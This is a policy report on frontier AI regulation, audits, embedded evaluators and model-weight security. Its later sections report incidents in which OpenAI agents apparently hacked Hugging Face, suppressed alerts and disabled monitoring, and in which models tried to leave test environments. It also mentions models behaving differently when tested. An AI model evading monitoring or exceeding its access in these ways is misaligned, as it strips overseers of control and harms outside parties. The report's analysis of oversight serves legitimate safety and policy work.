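| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model | Everyone |
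| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, tests models against them, applies safeguards, and reviews the test results and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessment, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, the criteria for updating the framework, and the risk from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight. The law requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets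 no minimum standard, so a company could arguably satisfy the outside assessment requirement by explaining that it seldom uses outside assessors.

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report could fit on one page. It gives the company's website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the longer document that many labs already publish with a model.

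A developer must publish this report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment, but even a limited release to partners who use it in their work does. A model that never leaves the company needs no public report, however capable it is.

An incident report briefly states the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

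The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab would apparently not have to report that thieves had copied its best model if nobody had yet been hurt.

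Under SB 53, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They don't have to send that version to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction has to ask for it.

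### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would fill several of these gaps. The House text drops the injury requirement, so developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred.

The bill would also require developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they redact, and to publish parts of their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result.

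Another clause would let a developer delay publishing a transparency report when it deploys a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, as long as the government gets the report on time. This suits a model that a few software companies use to find flaws in their own products. But the clause has no time limit, so a model could stay in confidential use for years before its report is published.

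The federal bill restricts false statements by developers less than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any setting, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The federal bill bans false statements by developers only in transparency reports, the registration statements of large developers, and the reports that very large developers would file after an outside assessment. In transparency reports, it bans only knowing falsehoods. A chief executive who gave a misleading account of a model's dangers in an interview could violate SB 53 but not the federal bill.

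### What a reader can check in a system card

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, which covers help with novel chemical and biological weapons. This finding shows the limits of public reporting.

A reader can compare this finding with the definitions in Anthropic's policy and see which safeguards the policy requires at each level. Anyone with an account can test whether the model refuses dangerous questions, and independent testers can rerun general benchmarks.

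None of this helps much with the CB-2 finding, which concerns what the model could do without its safeguards. Customers never get that version. If the public model refuses to discuss a novel pathogen, that shows the safeguard works, but not what the model could do without it. Outsiders cannot repeat the expert work behind the finding. Readers also can't tell how hard the testers tried, because a weak attempt to bring out a dangerous ability looks the same on paper as a strong attempt that failed.

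This problem is common across the industry. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that system cards often omit methodological details and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. SB 53 improves on this only slightly, because it requires large developers to summarise the extent of outside involvement but not to name those involved.

### Model weights

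The case for publishing weights is strongest in academic research. Almost no university can afford to train a frontier model, but a research group with the weights can study the model's internals, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time. Open weights also help competition, since a startup can build a product without depending on a rival's prices, and they let outsiders find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

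The case against releasing a model's weights is that the release can't be undone. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous a month after launch, its developer can switch off a function or ban a user. But people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

Supporters of open release often argue that a model adds little danger if the same help is already available elsewhere. SB 53 reflects only part of this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's open model. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, but the law may also count a risk that withholding one more model would hardly reduce.

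SB 53 does not ban the release of any model's weights, and its security provision covers only unreleased weights. The FRONTIER Act would not ban releasing weights either, but a release that calls for a new risk assessment would count as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to produce a new transparency report.

A lab deciding whether to publish a model's weights should test the model with its safeguards removed and with extra training in the dangerous skill being tested. Scores from the model with its safeguards in place are irrelevant to this decision, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A lab that is unsure can first offer the model through its own servers, then publish the weights several months later, after it has seen how people misuse the model.

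### Research methods

The case for publishing research depends on whether it makes models safer or more capable. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its developer is most useful if every lab has it. A more efficient training method also helps every lab, including those with poor safeguards, and reduces the compute needed to train a model with dangerous capabilities. Many results improve both safety and capability. For example, a better way to monitor an agent can also make it reliable enough to do longer tasks.

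Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety-relevant information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". These reasons deserve different treatment because keeping a weapon recipe from criminals benefits everyone, while keeping a training budget secret mainly benefits the company. Training compute also determines whether SB 53 applies to a model. A lab that won't publish the figure could still give it to a regulator in confidence.

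A lab can legitimately keep commercial secrets. If it had to publish its training methods, it would have less reason to pay for developing them, and foreign rivals could read them for free. But trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a safety result, because the lab can usually report what it found without explaining how it built the model.

Labs are most tempted to withhold unfavourable results. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published a report finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then cited the finding in a lawsuit against the company, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. He was entitled to use it, but other labs may conclude that silence is safer, which is an argument for making such disclosures compulsory.

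### Dangerous findings and limited releases

A lab can usually disclose that it has found something dangerous without publishing the details that would let someone use it. Software security has an established routine for this, in which the finder privately tells the program's maker, allows time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The secrecy is temporary because the danger largely ends once people install the fix.

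The ninety-day disclosure window used for software flaws doesn't suit biology, because nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly. A lab that discovers a dangerous biological method may therefore have to keep the details private indefinitely. It can still publish what kind of help the model gave, how the model compared with human experts, and what the lab did in response.

A lab can give a model a limited release, which is a middle course between publishing it and withholding it entirely. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A general release would have let attackers use the model to find software flaws before software makers could fix the ones it had already found. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra but held back its most advanced cyber functions.

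Restricting a whole model is safer, but it denies the model to everyone who wants help with accounting or chemistry homework. Restricting one function keeps the model available for those other tasks, but relies on safeguards that a determined user may get around. OpenAI has since widened access to its cyber tools in steps. It opened a model called GPT-6 Cyber to customers of its Daybreak Red programme after the model found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Publishing the number of flaws shows the public roughly how capable the model is without giving attackers an exploit.

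Limited releases have their own drawbacks. The company picks the partners, and large software firms are likelier to be on the list than a rural hospital with one IT technician. Independent researchers who are not on it cannot check the company's claims about the model, whether alarming or reassuring. The head start is also short. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the leaders by roughly four to seven months, so a defender who gets early access may have less than a year before similar abilities are freely available. (A single skill such as hacking could spread faster or slower than general ability.)

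### Four levels of assurance

Someone outside the lab has to examine the information it rightly keeps private. Banks and listed companies open confidential records to auditors, who publish their conclusion but not the records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, applies this to AI and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit.

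| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly queries to one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, partial access to the model's workings | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
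| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even with fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. The cost estimates are rough, but even the highest is small compared with a $100 million training run.

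The levels matter because an audit can be correct and still mislead. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks on a lab's main chatbot and finds it well protected. If the lab also has an internal version with the safeguards switched off and access to the company's servers, anyone who takes the finding as a verdict on the whole lab will be badly wrong. The finding will also be out of date if the lab gives the chatbot a new tool the following week, because the auditor never tested the chatbot with that tool.

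### Licensed verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would require the "very large" developers in its top tier to each hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. This second check would be more demanding than the yearly audit for large developers, which covers whether a company followed its own framework.

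The organisation would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and it would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to the final version before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the organisation another seven to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the government could review any redaction that looked too broad. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

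The standard for "good enough" is vague. The bill accepts a level of risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and two honest organisations could easily disagree about how to weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of a pandemic. The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient one. The bill counters this by setting rules on conflicts of interest and requiring the department to revoke a licence if the models an organisation approved turn out to be inadequately protected. It also makes licensed organisations immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Immunity would help persuade firms to enter a risky new business, but it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

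### The embedded evaluators

While the bill waits in Congress, some labs have voluntarily offered outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic promised evaluators access like that of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. That same month, Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, criticised the older method of testing a finished model just before release. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught that summer's incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers never see unless they work inside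 the company.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms of the two best-documented arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
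| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Substantive talks only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is brought in |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| If redactions go too far | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

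The details about METR come from Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, which also says the team cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, generally, the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for its rivals could leak the architecture, but says it will usually try to share it when there is a good enough reason.

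Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that its terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its own work an essential part of the deal. This right matters because a reader who knows what the evaluators could not examine won't mistake a narrow finding for a general assurance of safety.

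The other three agreements are narrower or shorter. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and intends to test the company's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

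Critics say that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. An employee with those restrictions would find it hard to do their job. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

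Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness, a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic will directly pay its first announced evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, and METR is a better choice in this respect. METR separates its embedded team even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

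METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 among the four assurance levels, since it combines internal records with free conversation among staff. Apollo's pilot has some of the access that AAL-2 requires but covers a much smaller part of the company. Neither reaches AAL-3, which would require several years and full access to every model. All of these arrangements depend on the lab's continued consent, and no law yet stops a company from ending one after an unwelcome report.

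### The record since January 2026

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but there is little public evidence of how well labs comply, partly because the statute exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incidents, anonymized and aggregated, in 2027 at the earliest.

The Hugging Face attack is the most informative case. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days in July, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later published a technical report and an independent one, which is a fairly full public account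 by industry standards. But a reporting deadline starts only when a company notices an incident, so neither California's 15-day deadline nor the bill's 72-hour deadline would have made OpenAI notice sooner.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the July attack. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which fits that category better. The public cannot tell whether the company also filed a report with the state. The July attack would almost certainly have qualified under the FRONTIER Act's wider definition.

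The state did not get the information it wanted through voluntary disclosure. Bonta opened an investigation in September, issued a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Bonta's office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents (The Vanguard USA). The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

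The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. This suggests that the older, broader laws were easier for the state to sue under, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI met its duties under SB 53. If the 80 incidents are real and most hurt nobody, SB 53 would have left nearly all of them out of the state's files. The Office of Emergency Services could make its first summary more useful by including the number of incidents of each type and the typical delay between discovery and report, neither of which would expose a trade secret or help an attacker.

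## Securing model weights and research

A frontier lab that keeps its weights private has to protect them from theft. Theft has the same effect as an open release, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards and the lab can't recall the copy. The thief also escapes the protections that run on the lab's own servers, such as request filters, misuse monitoring and account bans.

### What a lab has to protect

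*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why weights matter most. To reproduce a frontier model, a rival needs training data, good methods and a huge amount of computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

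Training methods are harder to guard than weights. Weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers, but a method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that rate, a rival that stole methods two years ahead of its own would need about a ninth of the compute. It would still need chips and skilled staff, whereas almost anyone who can rent servers could use stolen weights.

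Unreleased models need protection too, because they may be more advanced than anything a criminal can buy. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Evaluation results can also be dangerous, because records of hacking tests may contain working attacks and records of safeguard tests show which requests got through.

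### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed just over 30 experts from frontier labs, government and the security industry. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons, and the experts judged how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND then matched a security level to each class, and generally placed a defence against an attack at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack.

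| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual criminal hackers |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Well-known hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups |
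| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations worldwide |

RAND makes a weaker claim about SL5, its highest security level, than about the levels below it. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL5 also needs everything that SL3 requires.

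| | Typical measures at SL3 | Added by SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A central store on dedicated devices | A network with no outside connection, except for models in production use |
| Access | Approval by several people, through software that makes copying difficult | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Suppliers | Security that matches the lab's own | Products made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
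| Testing | Attacks by an elite outside team, including simulated insiders | An active search for flaws that nobody has reported |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Eight |

SL4 requires four layers and introduces a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the system. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to steal them. At 10 kilobytes a second, the theft takes more than three years.

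Such a limit suits a model that only a few researchers use. If a million customers each receive 200 bytes of text a second, the service sends out 200 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in under an hour and a half. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

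The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale is therefore more reliable for ordinary crime than for the attackers that worry governments most. RAND offers the lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard.

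### The scale in 2025 and 2026

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A lab that has prepared properly should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

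The draft puts the weights in "enclaves", each housed in a single building and part of a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Only software that the lab has tested and signed can run in an enclave. These restrictions would be impractical for a model that serves the public, but the draft is mainly meant for a lab close to automating AI research, where most of a model's value comes from internal use.

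Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. These contributions show interest at the labs, but they don't mean that the people named endorse the whole draft or that either lab has reached a particular security level.

Leading labs rarely place themselves on RAND's scale in public. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives only the speaker's own estimate of the labs' levels because they are "not publicly stated anywhere". The nearest substitute is a company's account of which attackers it tries to stop.

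Anthropic gave such an account in the policy it had in 2025, which Stelling and colleagues quote. Its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded novel attacks by states, for which Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. The list resembles RAND's SL3, but ASL is Anthropic's own scale, so the matching number does not prove that the two standards are equivalent. Outsiders would need test results to know whether Anthropic achieved the protection it aimed for.

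By April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. If those attackers include states making a targeted effort, a security standard like the one from 2025 would no longer be enough.

### What laws and company policies require

| Source | What it asks for | Does it set a minimum level? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how a large developer secures unreleased weights, which it must then follow | No |
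| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A similar account, with a yearly audit | Possibly, through later regulations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequate protection, and a security goal for those who sign the code | Yes, but in general terms |
| Company frameworks | Stronger security for more dangerous models | Some do, but the company chooses it |

California's SB 53 requires a developer's account of its security to cover theft and tampering by both insiders and outsiders. A developer that promised only passwords and locked doors might satisfy this disclosure rule, and would break the law only if it failed to use them. The law also allows redactions, which is sensible because a full description of a lab's defences would help a thief.

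Without giving away its defences, a lab could still disclose which class of attacker it aims to stop, when it was last independently tested, and whether the testers reached the weights. Customers and officials could then compare labs. RAND's scale suits this purpose because "SL3" indicates how much security a lab is aiming for while revealing almost nothing about details such as where its servers are.

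The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, would go beyond requiring a published account. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a Commerce Department official would have to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, including their sections on weight security. The bill does not make clear whether the official could require a certain strength of defence or only a certain amount of detail. If the official could set the strength of defence, regulations could require every large developer to reach SL3.

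The bill's maximum fine is $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a lab that ignored its own access rules for 30 days could owe $30 million.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A lab that planned only for amateurs would not meet this minimum. But the requirement is less specific than RAND's lists, and two companies could reasonably disagree about what is adequate.

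Of the twelve company policies METR compared in December 2025, all but Naver's covered weight security. OpenAI's framework requires "appropriate security controls" during development once a model reaches the High capability level. Anthropic's list of attackers was more informative than this wording, but Stelling and colleagues criticised the list for lacking a measurable standard of containment. A company can also lower its own requirements, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

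### The cost of isolation

Basic security is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Strong passwords, prompt software updates and encrypted storage hardly slow staff down. RAND expected their work to become noticeably less convenient at SL4, because the lab has to remove most of the software, devices and connections that an attacker could use.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. A researcher who studies a model's internals may need to run hundreds of small experiments on the weights. If each experiment needs a colleague's approval and a security review, the researcher will run fewer of them, and some of the lost work will be safety research.

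Better tools can reduce this conflict. A lab can let researchers run approved operations on the weights without letting them copy the file. It can also use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this was the right next step, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not intended to stop an attacker with physical access.

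The draft SL5 standard could also change how labs train their models. A large training run may use several data centres that constantly exchange updates. Under the draft, labs would have to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's limited connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative and acknowledge that training across several sites may not be feasible.

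Protecting research methods causes even more disruption, because researchers know them from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the work into compartments so that no one knows everything. At the second of their five levels, only the teams that need information receive it. At the fifth, researchers in the most sensitive compartments could not work across compartments, and the lab might need living quarters on site. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. A lab might reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and a lower level for most of its methods, which the report allows.

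Small labs can't spread these costs over thousands of employees. A single guard post staffed day and night needs at least five people working forty-hour weeks. For Larkfield, the sixty-person developer of the hacking model Heron, those five would equal 8% of its workforce, before it had paid for a secure building or an outside testing team. Larkfield could rent space from a cloud company that already has guards and locked server rooms, but it would still have to screen its own employees and control their access.

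Most universities can avoid the expensive security levels because they mainly study models whose weights are already public, and guarding a copy of a file that anyone can download is pointless. A university that trained a dangerous model itself would have a harder choice, because SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, which is difficult to combine with open laboratories and visiting students.

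### Should security depend on capability or company size?

The damage from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do. Heron is as good at hacking as the best models, so stealing it would help a criminal group with hacking about as much as stealing a model made by Google. The harm to the hospitals that the group attacks does not depend on Larkfield's revenue. That is the main argument for matching security to capability, as many company frameworks already do.

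American legislators have mostly used developer size instead. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require only large developers to publish an account of how they secure model weights, so neither would apply that duty to the hypothetical research lab with $3 billion in spending and no customers, although the EU's duty would cover it.

Larkfield may not be able to afford the security that Heron needs. It could then rent a secure facility, partner with a larger company, or leave the dangerous skill out of Heron's training. Some small firms would give up certain projects, which would be a real loss to competition, but exempting them would shift the burden to the people whom a stolen model could harm. Governments could reduce the loss by paying for shared secure data centres. For the highest levels of security, RAND thought even large labs would probably need help from national security agencies.

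Timing is harder, because a thief can copy the weights before the lab has tested the model, and a secure building takes years to plan and construct. Under a workable rule, the lab would set a provisional security level based on the planned compute and its previous model's abilities, then raise or lower it after testing. Larkfield, whose training budget was modest, would still not have been alerted to the need, so plans to train a model specifically in a hazardous skill should also trigger stronger protection.

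Capability should be judged against what is already public. If an equally capable hacking model becomes available for download, criminals would gain little by stealing Heron. Larkfield could then relax its most expensive security measures, but would still want to protect its trade secrets. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months in general ability, so a small lab might need the highest level of security for a fairly short time.

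A lab's size still matters somewhat because a large lab has more employees to bribe, more copies of its weights and more research worth stealing. A regulator could reasonably ask more of large labs, such as more frequent inspections, but these added risks do not justify exempting a small lab with a dangerous model.

### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models under test reached outside systems, and these incidents widened the duty of security from keeping attackers out to also keeping models contained. The two duties overlap, since blocking a computing cluster's outgoing traffic makes it harder both for a thief to send out the weights and for a model to reach the internet. Thiergart and colleagues had already classed a model that might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to that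 threat.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes work that began before those incidents became public. In early April, the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also made internal services verify each other's identity and expanded monitoring of its machines.

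Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the reassignment as a response to the summer's events. The reassignment gives a rough idea of how much staff time and product work a large lab gives up to improve security quickly, and Larkfield does not have 150 employees to move.

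The changes after July dealt mainly with containment. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It built a monitor that can block the attempt, end the task and alert a person when a model tries to leave a test environment. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now follow similar rules, with no internet access by default and a check of the environment before each evaluation.

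Rules for partners matter because a model can do damage from a tester's systems even if its weights are secure. A tester who uses a model through Anthropic's servers never holds the weights. Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it reported in July, but acknowledges that its earlier work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, criticised Anthropic for taking roughly three months to detect the earliest incident and for starting its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic conceded in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

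OpenAI announced its own plans for better security in late August. According to ITPro, it had already published an independent review by METR when Anthropic was still planning one.

RAND's SL4 measures include protecting monitoring logs in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't erase them. This would also help against models that could disable monitoring, like the OpenAI agents, although a lab would still need a way to stop the model in time.

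## Vetting the people who work at a frontier lab

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages a lab's models or research. Encryption and locked server rooms do little to stop such a person, who already has access. A lab therefore also has to decide whom to trust, how far to trust them, and how often to check that the trust is still justified.

### Theft, leaks, sabotage and coercion

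An insider may steal for a government, a rival company or a business of their own. The clearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, he stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology to benefit China (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019, and that he took documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China. The Justice Department called this the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China (The Washington Times, 2026).

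The 2024 indictment alleged that, from May 2022, he copied text from confidential files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google building.

A newer case has not reached a verdict. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The article adds that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI dismissed him, and he pleaded not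 guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

In a leak, unlike a theft, the insider gives the material to the public or the press. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them on the forum 4chan about a week later. Anyone a lab trusts with a copy can leak it, including people the lab does not employ.

Limits on outgoing data don't stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out of the building. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model.

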